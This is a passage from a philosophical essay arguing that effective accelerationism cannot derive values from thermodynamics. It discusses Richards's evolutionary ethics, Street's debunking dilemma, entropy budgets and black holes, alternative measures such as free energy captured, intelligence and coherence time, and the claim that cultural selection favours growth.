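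*Evolution to Autonomy* acknowledges that no standard approach to evolutionary ethics has won agreement on how to get from facts to values. But it suggests that Hume's doubts depend on a Newtonian picture of the world, which newer work on subjects such as complex systems has overtaken. This would help e/acc if it were right. However, Russell's proof of the is-ought gap holds the facts fixed, whatever they are, and varies only the standards, so it works just as well if new physics changes the facts in the premises.

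### Richards's defence

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, made the most determined attempt to show that an "ought" can be derived from an "is". He published "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" in 1986, and five philosophers replied. He restated his case and answered them in "Justification Through Biological Faith".

Richards wanted to show that moral conclusions follow if human beings evolved to care about the welfare of their community, to help people in distress even at some disadvantage to themselves, and to approve of others who do so. He asked his readers to assume that this happened and did not try to prove it. Humans might have evolved this way through kin selection, which favours traits that help relatives, together with group selection, which favours traits that help one's group in competition with others.

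One of his two main arguments was that we evolved to reason by moral rules as well as logical ones. A logical rule lets us go from "if it's raining, the road is wet" and "it's raining" to "the road is wet". Similarly, a moral rule lets us go from "this would enhance the good of the community" to "I ought to do it". On this view, a woman who sees a child drowning can infer that she ought to try to save him, and this is no more a fallacy than inferring that the road is wet.

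The other argument is for people who question the moral rule. It relies on a more general rule that if something is fundamentally of a certain kind, it ought to act accordingly. In his original article, Richards compared this to the way we say that thunder ought to follow lightning. On this argument, human beings ought to act altruistically because they are fundamentally altruistic creatures.

Alan Gewirth objected that evolution has also given us murderous impulses, so an appeal to evolution can't justify altruism in particular. Richards answered that altruistic and murderous impulses have different evolutionary causes, and that an act is moral only if the agent acts out of regard for the community's welfare. This answer addresses the explanation of altruism but not its justification, because both kinds of impulse evolved and Richards had to decide which was fundamental.

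William Hughes asked what "the good of the community" means. If everyone in a society agrees about it, Richards's theory seems to imply that people should conform, and if they disagree, it provides conflicting guidance. Richards replied that evolution gives people the urge to help the community and that culture determines what they count as helping. He accepted that, on this view, an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for the sake of his people could be acting morally. Many people would say that the priest meant well but did something terrible, and Richards's theory gives little basis for the second judgment.

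Hughes also thought that people dispute basic moral principles far more than basic logical ones. Richards had a good answer, citing a study of scientists with no training in logic. In the study, 11 percent failed to recognise the rule in the example about the road as valid. Almost 60 percent failed with another simple rule, which takes us from "if it's raining, the road is wet" and "the road isn't wet" to "it isn't raining".

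Laurence Thomas and Roger Trigg doubted that evolution would have produced this kind of altruism. An altruist surrounded by selfish people tends to lose out, as does someone who spends his resources on strangers instead of his children. Richards replied that kindness to strangers usually requires little sacrifice, and that it could have helped one small tribe prevail over another. In any case, he argued only for what follows if the evolutionary story is true.

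The main weakness is that a rule taking us from "this would help the community" to "I ought to do it" plays the same role as a bridge premise, and calling it a rule of inference does not make it valid. Evolution could explain why we find an inference compelling without showing that it is a good one. For example, people seem naturally inclined to think, wrongly, that a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails. In the thunder example, "ought" means only that we expect thunder.

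Richards's answers suggest that he relied on some other standard. He said that if our altruism faded away and people came to call "if it feels good, do it" the highest moral principle, they would be moral in name only. But if our rules have authority because we evolved to use them, it's unclear why a rule that our descendants evolved to use would have less.

A supporter of e/acc could borrow Richards's more general rule and argue that because human beings are fundamentally systems that dissipate free energy, they ought to dissipate it. But people already do this even when asleep, giving off roughly 80 watts of heat. A supporter who also accepted the rest of Richards's argument would have a duty to promote the community's welfare, and so could favour growth only where it helped the community.

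### Street's dilemma

The advocates of evolutionary ethics discussed so far wanted evolution to support moral beliefs, but other writers use it to undermine them, which is known as debunking. Ruse (2009) opens *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* with a line he and Wilson wrote in 1985, in which they call ethics an illusion that evolved by natural selection because it makes us cooperate.

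Sharon Street gave the best-known argument of this type in a 2006 paper, "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value". She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or worth doing whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Her premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. For example, nearly everyone thinks we have reason to stay alive and look after our children, and creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. The realist must then say whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value.

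If the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values had nothing to do with which values are correct, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours were even roughly correct. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the winds and tides determine where the boat goes.

Natural selection can explain why we think we should care for our children without assuming any independent truths about value. Parents who felt strongly about their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not there were such truths for them to grasp. The claim that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value is a poor explanation by comparison, because it adds an assumption that isn't needed. A similar claim is more plausible for beliefs about predators such as tigers, since accurate beliefs about them helped people survive.

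Some realists, including David Enoch, reply that there is a third possibility. If survival is good, and selection led us to value it, then our beliefs match the truth although neither caused the other. Street answers that "survival is good" is itself one of the beliefs in question. Realists respond that we can't check any of our faculties without relying on some of them, and the dispute continues.

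Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things, not that nothing matters. If so, it's no surprise that evolution influenced our values, because there were no independent truths about value for it to lead us away from.

When Leahy said that he valued friendship, Verdon suggested that people evolved to like it. If Verdon meant this as a debunking argument, it failed, because Leahy had said only that he liked friendship. Even if Leahy had claimed that friendship is objectively good, the argument would apply at least as strongly to growth. Selection very plausibly produced the wish to survive, to have descendants, and to command more resources than one's rivals. The first item in Street's list of values that selection explains is the belief that we have reason to promote our own survival, which is close to Verdon's own aim of making civilization persist.

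Physicists don't find the value of growth in their equations, though a supporter of e/acc might say that it comes from physics and not from an evolved preference. People who have read the equations judge that growth is good, and they make that judgment with evolved brains. If evolutionary origins discredit a value, they discredit the value of growth as well as that of friendship. If they don't, Leahy can go on valuing friends and puppies, and Verdon needs another argument for ranking growth above them.

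### Functions and interests

Moore and Broad's objections to inferring a value from a trend do not depend on anything specific to evolution, so they apply equally to thermodynamic trends. In one respect, though, defenders of evolutionary ethics had more to support their argument than e/acc does.

Natural selection produces organs with functions and organisms with interests. A heart can fail to perform its function, a plant can do badly in a drought, and an injured dog can need help. These facts don't amount to a duty, since a tapeworm also does well or badly and nobody thinks we ought to look after it. But functions and interests resemble value, which gives Waddington and Richards a natural starting point.

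Dissipating energy does not by itself make a system capable of failing or being harmed. A hurricane takes in heat from warm seas, keeps its shape for days and dissipates a great deal of energy. When it reaches land and weakens, it has not failed at anything, and nothing bad has happened to it. The same is true of a candle flame when someone blows it out.

Dissipation did lead to creatures with interests, as a defender may point out, since living things are driven, dissipating systems too. But it did so only with the help of selection, and those interests don't rise and fall with the amount of energy involved. Many tumours, for example, show up on medical scans because they take in more glucose than the healthy tissue around them. The patient is using more free energy than before and is worse off.

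## Why entropy cannot rank futures

Suppose the earlier objections all fail, and people ought to bring about whatever thermodynamics favours. They would still need a way to tell which of two futures is better. Entropy is the obvious candidate, since the *Notes* name it as what the favoured futures produce. Physicists can also calculate it, which they cannot do for happiness or justice. So let us assume that more entropy is better and see which futures rank highest.

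### Obeying the law, and obeying it faster

The second law of thermodynamics allows very different futures. People could spread through the galaxy and build solar collectors around its stars, stay on Earth and hold their energy use at today's level for a million years, or all die from a virus next winter. Total entropy rises in all three, so we can't rank them by whether they obey the second law, just as we can't judge how well people play chess by whether their moves are legal.

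A supporter will answer that the aim is to produce as much entropy as possible, not just to obey the second law. That aim could distinguish the three futures, but it is unclear whether it means producing the most entropy in total or producing it at the fastest rate.

The second law gives the direction of change but not its speed. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, so the law permits diamond to turn into graphite, but the change is far too slow to notice. Its speed depends on the energy barriers between the two arrangements of carbon, which chemists study separately in kinetics.

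Two hypothetical civilizations each have 1,000 units of the same fuel. One burns 100 units a year and lasts ten years, while the other burns one unit a year and lasts a thousand. Both produce the same entropy in the end, so someone who cares about the total has no reason to prefer either. Someone who cares about the rate prefers the fast civilization for the first ten years and the slow one for the next 990. To prefer the fast one overall, we would have to add that entropy is better sooner than later. It can be better to have a medicine sooner because patients may die waiting for it, but no one is waiting for entropy to be produced.

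### The entropy budget of the universe

Whether all futures end with the same total entropy depends on where physicists draw the boundary. Egan and Lineweaver (2009) drew it in two ways in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*. They first estimated the entropy of everything in the observable universe, treated as a region that expands along with space. Their unit is Boltzmann's constant, k. For comparison, the 1,000 joules that passed from the hot coffee to the cool room added about 4 × 10^22 k of entropy.

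| Part of the observable universe | Entropy, in units of k |
|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3 × 10^104 |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10^97 |
| Light left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10^89 |
| Neutrinos left over from the Big Bang | 5 × 10^89 |
| Gas between stars and between galaxies | 7 × 10^81 |
| Stars | 1 × 10^81 |

The giant black holes at the centres of galaxies account for nearly all the entropy of the observable universe. Stars account for about one part in 3 × 10^23, and the entropy budget has no entry for living things.

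Black holes account for most of the total entropy because of gravity. Gas in a box spreads out as its entropy rises, but a large cloud of gas in space contracts under its own gravity and gives off heat, and in the extreme case it becomes a black hole. Physicists don't know how to calculate the entropy of gravity in general. Egan and Lineweaver therefore counted it only for black holes and a faint background of gravitational radiation, so the total could change. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *Biocosmology*, note that the black hole in the galaxy M87 is heavier than expected, which may raise the estimate by a factor of a few. The physicist Roger Penrose's earlier estimate was roughly a thousand times lower because he assumed that the black hole in our galaxy was typical.

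If astronomers discovered a thousand planets full of happy people, most of us would think the universe was better than we had supposed. We wouldn't think so if they discovered that its black holes were heavier than expected.

Egan and Lineweaver also drew the boundary at the cosmic event horizon. Physicists assign this horizon an entropy proportional to its area, as they do for a black hole. Its entropy is about 2.6 × 10^122 k, roughly 20 billion billion times that of everything inside. *From entropy to gravitational entropy* (2023) reports a calculation in which the horizon has accounted for most of the total entropy since 10^-20 seconds after the Big Bang, long before there were atoms. Cortês and colleagues give a formula for the horizon's final entropy, about 3 × 10^122 k, that contains only constants of nature and the strength of dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe.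 If that strength stays the same, the final figure doesn't depend on anything people do, and the horizon's entropy has already reached most of it.

With this boundary, the final total gives every future practically the same score. Futures can differ more if we go back to the region that expands with space, but even there a theoretical limit on the entropy levels off at around 10^123 k, according to Egan's doctoral thesis, *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010). The universe is far below any such limit, and Egan and Lineweaver remark that this is why dissipative processes continue and life can exist. Living things depend on the gap between actual and maximum possible entropy, which a person who sincerely wanted to maximize entropy would want to close.

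### Feeding a black hole

The quickest way to close it is to put things into black holes. The entropy of a black hole that doesn't rotate is

S = 4πGM²k ÷ (ħc)

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because the mass is squared, a hole with twice the mass has four times the entropy, and each extra kilogram adds more entropy the larger the hole already is. For a small addition, the gain per kilogram is 8πGMk ÷ (ħc).

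Dropping one kilogram of any material into a black hole of ten solar masses, or about 2 × 10^31 kilograms, increases the black hole's entropy by about 10^48 k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The most entropy a civilization could produce from that kilogram by ordinary dissipation is about 2 × 10^39 k. It would have to convert the whole kilogram into energy, about 9 × 10^16 joules, and release it as heat in deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, which no known machine can do. Dropping the kilogram into the black hole produces over 400 million times as much entropy and requires only accurate aim.

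The energy humanity now uses in a year, about 620 exajoules, adds about 1.6 × 10^41 k of entropy when it ends up as heat at the temperature of the Earth's surface. Dropping one kilogram into the black hole adds as much entropy as nearly seven million years of that energy use. Dropping in the whole Earth would add roughly a billion billion times as much entropy as the planet will produce from sunlight over the next five billion years, and the deaths of everyone on it would make a negligible difference to the total.

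A supporter might reply that only a very advanced civilization could move planets into black holes, so the goal still favours growth. Clément Vidal's speculative book *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses black holes as "attractors for intelligence". But this goal would make a civilization valuable only as a tool. It would have reason to keep its schools open only if they trained people to move more planets, and once that work was done, it should throw itself into a black hole too.

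### A tree and three planets

Life has surprisingly little effect on the rate at which entropy increases on Earth or around the Sun. Supporters could restrict their goal to that rate if they think black holes are an unfair objection to a movement mostly concerned with the next few centuries, but the restriction would not give life a much larger role.

In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, dr_s imagines a tree and its soil behind a force field that only radiation can cross. The leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, which the tree later burns, giving off heat. The rest of the light warms the trunk and the ground directly. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm bare soil, and nearly all of it would still end up as heat at about the same temperature. In the original setup, the tree eventually dies and rots, which increases entropy significantly again.

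Plants have some effect on how much entropy land produces. Leaves evaporate water, so they stay cooler than bare ground on a sunny day, and heat given off at 25 °C carries about 3 percent more entropy than the same heat given off at 35 °C. But leaves also usually reflect more light than dark, wet soil does, so they absorb less of it. It would be strange if the case for keeping a forest depended on which effect is larger.

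dr_s next compares the Earth with Mercury. Mercury's radius is only 0.38 times the Earth's, but each square metre of it receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight, because it is closer to the Sun and its distance varies. The two planets therefore take in roughly the same amount of solar energy and give it off again as heat, yet one has rainforests and the other has craters. Strictly, the Earth produces perhaps 40 percent more entropy, because it gives off its heat at a lower temperature. It owes that lead mainly to its distance from the Sun and not to its inhabitants.

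If the Earth were lifeless and perfectly black, it would absorb all the sunlight that reaches it. Clouds, ice and deserts now reflect about three-tenths of that light. The black planet would produce about 30 percent more entropy than the living one, so ranking futures by entropy production would place the lifeless planet higher.

People can add to total entropy by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. dr_s points out that burning coal only gives back sunlight that plants stored long ago, whereas splitting uranium releases energy that didn't come from sunlight. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would add much more entropy, because energy that now leaves the solar system as sunlight would leave as heat at around room temperature, with about twenty times the entropy. This is the best case for the claim that growth and entropy go together, but a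 thick shell of soot around the Sun would have the same effect.

Cortês and colleagues offer the supporter a more surprising defence, that life may contribute far more to the entropy of the universe than the standard count allows. On that count, life contributes almost nothing, if only because the Earth contains such a tiny fraction of the universe's particles. But they argue that living things keep creating new possibilities, as when the evolution of one species makes room for others, so the number of states open to the biosphere could grow explosively, perhaps enough to matter on a cosmic scale. If so, maximizing entropy might mean maximizing life.

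The paper describes its results as far from firmly established, and advises readers to often imagine quotation marks around "entropy" when it applies the word to living things. It also counts possibilities, which the second law does not describe, so a supporter who adopted this measure would lose the connection with thermodynamics. Having more possibilities is not necessarily better, either. For example, a new family of parasites creates many possibilities, including for other parasites that can live on them.

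### The case for minimizing entropy

Others have drawn the opposite advice from the same law. Vidal's book has a section on "thermodynamical ethics", an ethics whose aim is to minimize entropy. In 1912, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald similarly urged people to put energy to use rather than waste it.

The reasoning is at least as natural as e/acc's. Everything we care about needs free energy, every process uses some up, and nobody can make more. A family living on a fixed inheritance would be thrifty for the same reason. Verdon and bayeslord recommend using free energy faster, though they hope to find more sources beyond the solar system. Both sides accept the same physics, so their different conclusions must come from something else.

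Minimizing entropy is no better as a complete account of what matters. A strict minimizer would have to oppose every birth, because babies give off heat, and would have to favor putting out the stars. Ostwald avoids this by telling people to use energy well, but then someone has to decide which uses are good. Thrift makes sense because there are things worth saving for, so the thrifty family also has to decide what its money is for.

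### The false vacuum exchange

Many supporters will say this is irrelevant because e/acc was never about entropy. A viewer's notes, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, paraphrase Verdon making this point in his debate with Connor Leahy. Leahy said that e/acc was not about maximizing entropy, and Verdon agreed, saying it was about maximizing "the free energy". Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

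Leahy was referring to a real hypothesis in physics that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event could create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. ML Street Talk's chapter list places an earlier discussion of this idea about half an hour into the debate, after one on whether any technology should be banned. By the viewer's account, Verdon had eventually granted that some technologies possibly should be. Leahy later asked instead whether someone pursuing Verdon's own goal should cause the catastrophe.

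The viewer thought the question was in bad faith. He believed Leahy's method was to get his opponent to state a goal and then push it to the extreme, which makes any goal look absurd. Applied to Leahy's own liking for puppies and friendship, the same method would lead to the conclusion that nobody will grow food because everyone will be busy cuddling puppies. It would also imply that a person who wants to stop AI progress should hope for human extinction, since that would stop it.

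Readers of the post defended Leahy. One pointed out that stopping AI is a means to an end, so someone who wants it can drop it when it no longer serves that end. Verdon, by contrast, seemed to define good as growth. Another reader said that in ordinary conversation we assume people will make sensible exceptions, but "physics doesn't have a concept of 'reasonable'". The exponent in Crooks's relation contains the entropy produced, with no correction for cases we would find appalling.

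The viewer's complaint is generally fair in debates. Most people, Leahy included, value several things, so showing that one of them would be terrible alone proves nothing. But someone who offers a measure for ranking futures can't give this answer, because the measure is supposed to determine the ranking. If he makes an exception for the false vacuum, he must have judged that outcome by some other standard, which raises the questions of what that standard is and why we shouldn't use it for the other futures too.

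However, Leahy's example works much better against entropy than against free energy. Another reader asked how anyone could harness the energy from a collapsing vacuum. Nobody could, because the bubble would destroy all the machinery. If e/acc wants civilizations to *capture* free energy, it has good reason to oppose the collapse.

Verdon's wording causes a different problem. The universe's free energy can only fall, and it falls by exactly the amount dissipated. Taken literally, maximizing free energy means wanting as little as possible to happen, which is what the minimizers want. One reader noticed that this was the opposite of the thermodynamic tendency, and another suggested that Verdon had meant the rate at which free energy is dissipated. But that is the rate of entropy production multiplied by a temperature, so the soot and black paint examples apply again, which leaves "capture" as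 the only reading that gives e/acc a distinct goal.

### Four replacements for entropy

Verdon has proposed several measures besides entropy, and we can test them by seeing how they rank two futures that are easy to tell apart. In one, ten billion people live long, free and interesting lives on 20 trillion watts, which is about what humanity uses now. In the other, a swarm of machines, which I will call the replicator, has taken the planets apart and uses half of the Sun's output, 1.9 × 10^26 watts, to repair and copy itself. However clever the machines are, they have no experiences, so nothing is ever good or bad for them.

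#### Free energy captured

The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale into a formula, K = (log P − 6) ÷ 10, where P is a civilization's power in watts and the logarithm is to base ten. The ten billion people score 0.73 and the replicator scores 2.03. The gap looks modest because the scale is logarithmic, but the replicator captures about ten trillion times as much energy. On Manifold, Hsu described almost the same outcome to Verdon as a success. In his example, alien visitors come back later and are amazed to find that we now capture half of our Sun's energy, but he didn't mention whether any people were still alive.

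Verdon counts only energy that goes towards the "sustenance and growth" of civilization. This would exclude the replicator if a civilization has to contain someone whose life can go well. That definition is reasonable, but it settles the ranking through a judgment about whose existence matters, before anyone measures energy use.

Verdon also turns the scale into practical advice. Asked what an anxious young scientist should do, he said to follow the "Kardashev gradient", the direction in which the scientist's own actions would move civilization up the Kardashev scale fastest. He suggested rocket companies, AI labs and biotechnology. But always taking the steepest way up leads to a local optimum, a point higher than everything near it but seldom the highest overall. Verdon himself objected to maximizing pleasure because it leads to bad local optima. His advice also doesn't help someone decide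 whether to leave a job at a rocket company to look after his dying father.

#### Energy turned into utility

The *Notes* express hope for civilizations that convert free energy into utility on an ever larger scale. If utility means usefulness for survival, the replicator has plenty of it. If it means the satisfaction of preferences, whether the replicator has any depends on whether a machine that feels nothing can have preferences. If it means well-being, the people's future ranks higher, since the replicator has none.

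The last reading gives the right answer, but energy then matters only as a means to well-being, which is the ordinary measure Verdon set out to replace.

On Manifold, Verdon described capitalism as a system that keeps a ledger of value and gives self-interested people a reason to serve one another. A supporter could use that ledger to put a number on utility. Prices are real information about what people want, but they reflect what people can pay as well as what they need. We could call the replicator's economy worthless because it has no customers only if we had already decided that value requires customers.

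#### Intelligence

Verdon's company designs hardware that he hopes will yield 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He told Manifold that multiplying intelligence per watt by the number of watts a civilization controls gives its total intelligence, which he considers the ultimate good.

The multiplication assumes that intelligence comes in units that add up, as energy does. IQ scores don't add up because they only rank people against one another, so two people who score 100 are not equivalent to one who scores 200. Even if someone finds a suitable unit, the result will usually depend mostly on the number of watts. For their total to match the replicator's, the ten billion people would need to get about ten trillion times more intelligence from each watt than it does. The improvement Verdon hopes for is a tiny fraction of that.

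The replicator would lose if it were stupid enough, but Verdon's account of how systems become smart gives no reason to expect it to be stupid. He says that they learn to predict an increasingly complex environment so that it doesn't surprise and destroy them, and a machine that feels nothing could be extremely good at this. A supporter might add that intelligence should count only when a conscious being has it, or when it serves worthwhile ends. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither comes from physics. Most of us already accept something like the second, since we don't admire a poisoner more for being ingenious.

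#### Coherence time

The most interesting proposal is to maximize "the coherence time of civilization". Verdon took the phrase from quantum computing, where coherence time is how long a component keeps its quantum state before noise from its surroundings destroys it. He had already said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that life is a kind of coherent state that maintains itself by acquiring and consuming free energy. A civilization with a long coherence time would hold together for a long time, which sounds much closer to something people want than entropy does.

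A physicist measuring coherence time in the laboratory chooses a state to preserve, then measures how long a component stays close to it. To measure a civilization's coherence time, we would also have to choose what must stay the same, such as our genes, our languages, our laws, or the existence of people at all. Each choice gives a different answer. If we chose the flow of energy, a replicator could have a very long coherence time, because it could check every copy for errors and continue unchanged for billions of years.

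Verdon sees part of this difficulty. He said on Manifold that a system that stays the same becomes unfit as its surroundings change, while one that changes quickly loses its connection with what it used to be. He presented this as a trade-off, which seems right, but physics doesn't determine how much of ourselves we should give up to last longer. Two people can agree about all the probabilities and still disagree about whether to accept uploaded minds as their successors.

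Persistence can also conflict with energy use. Suppose one civilization uses 100 times as much power as we do and collapses after a thousand years, while another uses as much as we do and lasts a million. The first has the higher peak power, but the second lasts a thousand times as long and uses ten times as much energy in total. Verdon says that capturing free energy is correlated with persistence, and that may well be true of most living things. But we can't use the correlation to choose between them when they conflict, as they might when we decide how fast to develop a dangerous technology.

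Verdon doesn't seem to treat persistence as the final standard. He described a nightmare in which a world government uses a single powerful AI to manufacture consent and rule forever, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He also predicted that such a regime would stagnate until an asteroid wiped it out. But if the regime could deflect asteroids and lasted for a billion years, it would have a very long coherence time, and Verdon would probably still oppose it.

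#### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does it rank the flourishing society above the replicator? | Value judgment needed to secure that ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy produced | No | More entropy is not what makes a future better |
| Free energy captured | No | Only energy that serves beings whose lives can go well counts |
| Energy turned into utility | Only if utility means well-being, or something else the replicator lacks | Well-being is what matters |
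| Intelligence | Only if the replicator has less of it | Intelligence counts only in conscious beings, or for good ends |
| Coherence time | Only if the replicator falls apart sooner | What has to last is a society of people living well |

The measures most closely connected to physics do worst at ranking futures, while utility, understood as well-being, can give the right answer by definition but has the least to do with physics. This makes it tempting to rely on entropy when someone asks for the science and on utility when someone asks why we should care. *On the debate between jezos and leahy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticizes Verdon for often doing something similar, making a reasonable claim and then switching to a much stronger one a minute later.

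A more modest supporter could say that energy capture is only a rough indicator, like gross domestic product, which economists find useful even though it goes up when people spend money repairing flood damage. Energy use is somewhat useful in the same way. People in countries with very little of it tend to die younger, and a village that gets electricity can refrigerate its vaccines. But we trust these indicators because we can check them against what they are supposed to indicate, such as how long people live. An indicator is most likely to mislead when people aim at it directly (Goodhart's law) and when they apply it far outside the range where anyone has checked it. E/acc proposes to do both, and all the evidence that more energy goes with better lives comes from societies in which human beings were using the energy.

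On Manifold, Verdon once ranked two imagined futures for the Earth, one under the world government and one with smooth acceleration. He said the accelerated Earth would be better because its people would have very long lives of very high quality, advanced technology, less strain on the planet and protection from asteroids. He also expected them to command far more energy, with their computers in orbit around the Sun. But most of his reasons for preferring this Earth were about how well its people would live, and he described the other as "no way to live".

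## The reply that surviving values favour growth

In a thread on X, where he posts as Beff Jezos, Verdon mocked "doomers" for insisting that nobody can derive an ought from an is. He replied that "you literally can derive what ought to be (what is probable)" from the equations of out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics. He then admitted to "purposefully misconstruing" the two terms, but said there was a real argument, because selection among cultures makes the two converge.

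According to this argument, people decide what they ought to do by consulting their values, which they get from their culture. Cultures compete, and those that help their members to grow tend to spread, so the value systems that survive will be those that favour growth. Verdon uses the term "memetic fitness" for a culture's success at spreading, and he thinks that memetic fitness, like genetic evolution, is a by-product of dissipative adaptation.

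This selection argument could support a new meaning for "ought", a forecast about which values will last, or advice to start valuing growth before someone who already does displaces you. Verdon moves freely between the three, but they need different answers.

### Two meanings of "ought"

English speakers sometimes use "ought" for what they expect. A commuter may say that the 8:15 ought to be late, since it nearly always is, and then complain that it ought to be on time. The first remark is a prediction and the second appeals to a standard, so they don't contradict each other. People who cite Hume against e/acc use the word in the second sense. An equation that gave the exact probability of a late train would have no bearing on the commuter's complaint.

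The thread also overstates the physics. It says that what is probable "simply depends" on the free energy a system dissipates, but that is only one of the four terms in England's equation.

Verdon's case depends on the claim that the two meanings converge. He admits to the wordplay, so it would be unfair to treat it as his whole case.

### A forecast about which values will last

Verdon attributes the convergence to "post-selection". Physicists use this term for keeping only the runs of an experiment that ended in a certain way. Applied to culture, the idea is that anyone in the distant future will find only the value systems that survived.

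If those value systems do all favour growth, it follows that people in the distant future will think they ought to grow, but not that they will be correct. A thousand years ago, most large societies that had come through centuries of war and trade accepted slavery in some form, so an observer could have reported that surviving values favoured it. A supporter may answer that slavery eventually lost because free labour is more productive. Economic historians disagree about that, and Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in 1974 that slave plantations in the American South were more efficient than free farms. We can decide whether slavery was wrong without settling that dispute.

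Selection is also an odd reason to accept a value, since debunking arguments such as Street's treat it as a reason for doubt. Dale and Saad (2024) apply such arguments to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*.

The forecast that surviving values will favour growth may be wrong, because an idea can spread without helping the people who hold it. A chain letter, for example, spreads by threatening readers with bad luck, and forwarding it only wastes their time and postage. Verdon believes that harmful ideas can spread too. He told Manifold that doomerism is a "mind virus", and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he described pessimism about technology as spreading virally with the help of algorithms. He would presumably add that pessimistic cultures die out in the long run. That may be true, but a long-run forecast is of little use for predicting the next few decades, when he thinks the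 pessimists might have prevailed without a movement like his.

Verdon says that accelerationists are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas, while a doomer who retreats to a bunker selects himself out of the gene pool. He said on Manifold that some people will refuse to climb the Kardashev scale and that others will leave them behind. Hsu remarked that the ones left behind can always join the Amish, North American Christian communities that restrict their use of modern technology. But the Amish have grown from a few thousand people in 1900 to around 400,000, doubling about every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children join the church. San Francisco, where Verdon says founders tend towards e/acc, has one of the smallest shares of children of any large American city.

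The Amish rely on the technological society around them for defence and much else, and their population can't keep doubling forever. But their success shows that population, wealth and energy use don't always grow together, and that different values promote growth in each. Anyone who forecasts that "growth" will win therefore has to specify which kind they mean.

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Verdon that cultures evolve by natural selection. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he calls the process literally Darwinian, but he thinks we have broken it. Over the Mountains' *When Culture Stops Evolving* summarises his view that cultural evolution long kept our values fitted to reality, but that the four conditions it depends on have failed over the last three centuries. One condition is diversity, because if most of the world comes to share one culture, selection has few alternatives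 to act on, and harmful values can persist for generations before a rival replaces them. Hanson often cites falling birth rates as an example. Verdon might welcome this as support for his defence of variety. But if Hanson is right, the values now spreading around the world are a poor guide to which values can last.

### Grow or die

The third use of the selection argument is practical. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that "the options are to grow or die", and in the later interview he changed this to "accelerate or die". Hsu illustrated the idea with a world divided into two regions, one that slows AI down and one that lets it advance unchecked. He expected the second to dominate and the first to become irrelevant.

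Advice of this kind is often good. A doctor may tell a patient to stop smoking if he wants to see his grandchildren grow up. Kant called such advice a hypothetical imperative, because it applies only to someone who has the relevant aim. It doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone, since the patient supplies the aim. Similarly, "grow or die" gives people a reason to grow if they want to persist, growth helps them do so, and they don't care more about something that growth would damage.

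Some people care about other things more than whether their group survives. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States, forbade sex even within marriage and relied on converts and adopted orphans for new members. They had several thousand members in the middle of the nineteenth century and now have only a handful, in Maine. Anyone could have warned them in 1850 that celibacy was a poor way to make a religion last. They could have replied that God asked them to be faithful, not numerous. The decline in their numbers doesn't show that they were mistaken about God, though they may have been.

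Verdon doesn't put his own survival first either. He told Fridman that he is "for death", because a world in which nobody died would stop adapting, and that he doesn't see himself as an optimum that has to stick around forever. The advice to grow or die must therefore be about the survival of something other than the person who follows it.

### Two societies

Suppose two societies start out the same size, and one grows at 3 percent a year and the other at 1 percent. After 200 years the first is about 369 times its original size and the second about 7.3 times, so the first is about 50 times as large as the second. If size brings power, the larger society can probably do what it likes with the smaller one. This argument, which doesn't require any thermodynamics, is the best case for "grow or die".

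Now suppose that the faster society's way of growing creates some chance each year of a disaster that destroys it completely, perhaps because it releases new technologies before testing them. The slower society faces no such risk. The expected size of the faster society is then 369 multiplied by its chance of surviving all 200 years.

| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 200 years | Expected size of the faster society | Size of the slower society |
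|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 369 | 7.3 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 136 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 13% | 49 | 7.3 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 6.5 | 7.3 |

A society that grows 3 percent a year but faces a 2 percent yearly risk of destruction will almost certainly perish eventually. Even its expected size falls below that of a rival that grows 1 percent a year without that risk, because 1.03 × 0.98 is slightly less than 1.01. Selection for growth therefore doesn't always favour the fastest-growing society.

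A supporter could fairly object that the slower society also faces dangers, such as asteroids and faster neighbours. The comparison therefore depends on the extra risk that comes with speed. In this example, the faster society can take on nearly two percentage points of extra risk a year before it loses its advantage in expected size. If growth makes a society safer overall, it should grow faster, but we need evidence about particular technologies to find out whether growth does this.

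The middle rows of the table are more troubling. With 1,000 pairs of these societies on separate planets and a yearly risk of 1 percent for the fast ones, about 866 of the fast societies would perish within 200 years, but the remaining 134 would hold almost nine-tenths of all the wealth. A visitor would find that the richest societies all believed in speed, and might conclude that speed was the way to survive. The convergence Verdon predicted would have happened, yet a society that followed the survivors' example would have had about a 13 percent chance of lasting the 200 years.

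Humanity doesn't have a thousand planets, and selection can remove reckless societies only if others survive to replace them. A disaster in the fast society, such as a pandemic, might also destroy its slow neighbour despite that neighbour's caution, and then there may be nobody left to learn from it.

Verdon's main reply to worries about risk is that adaptation needs variety. On Manifold he compared a free market to a crowd of walkers exploring a landscape of ideas, and accused the doomers of wanting to stop the exploration to feel in control. Hsu suggested that they would propose a compromise that keeps as much variety as possible while minimising the risk of catastrophe for humanity. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because the unpredictable breakthroughs also come from the extremes.

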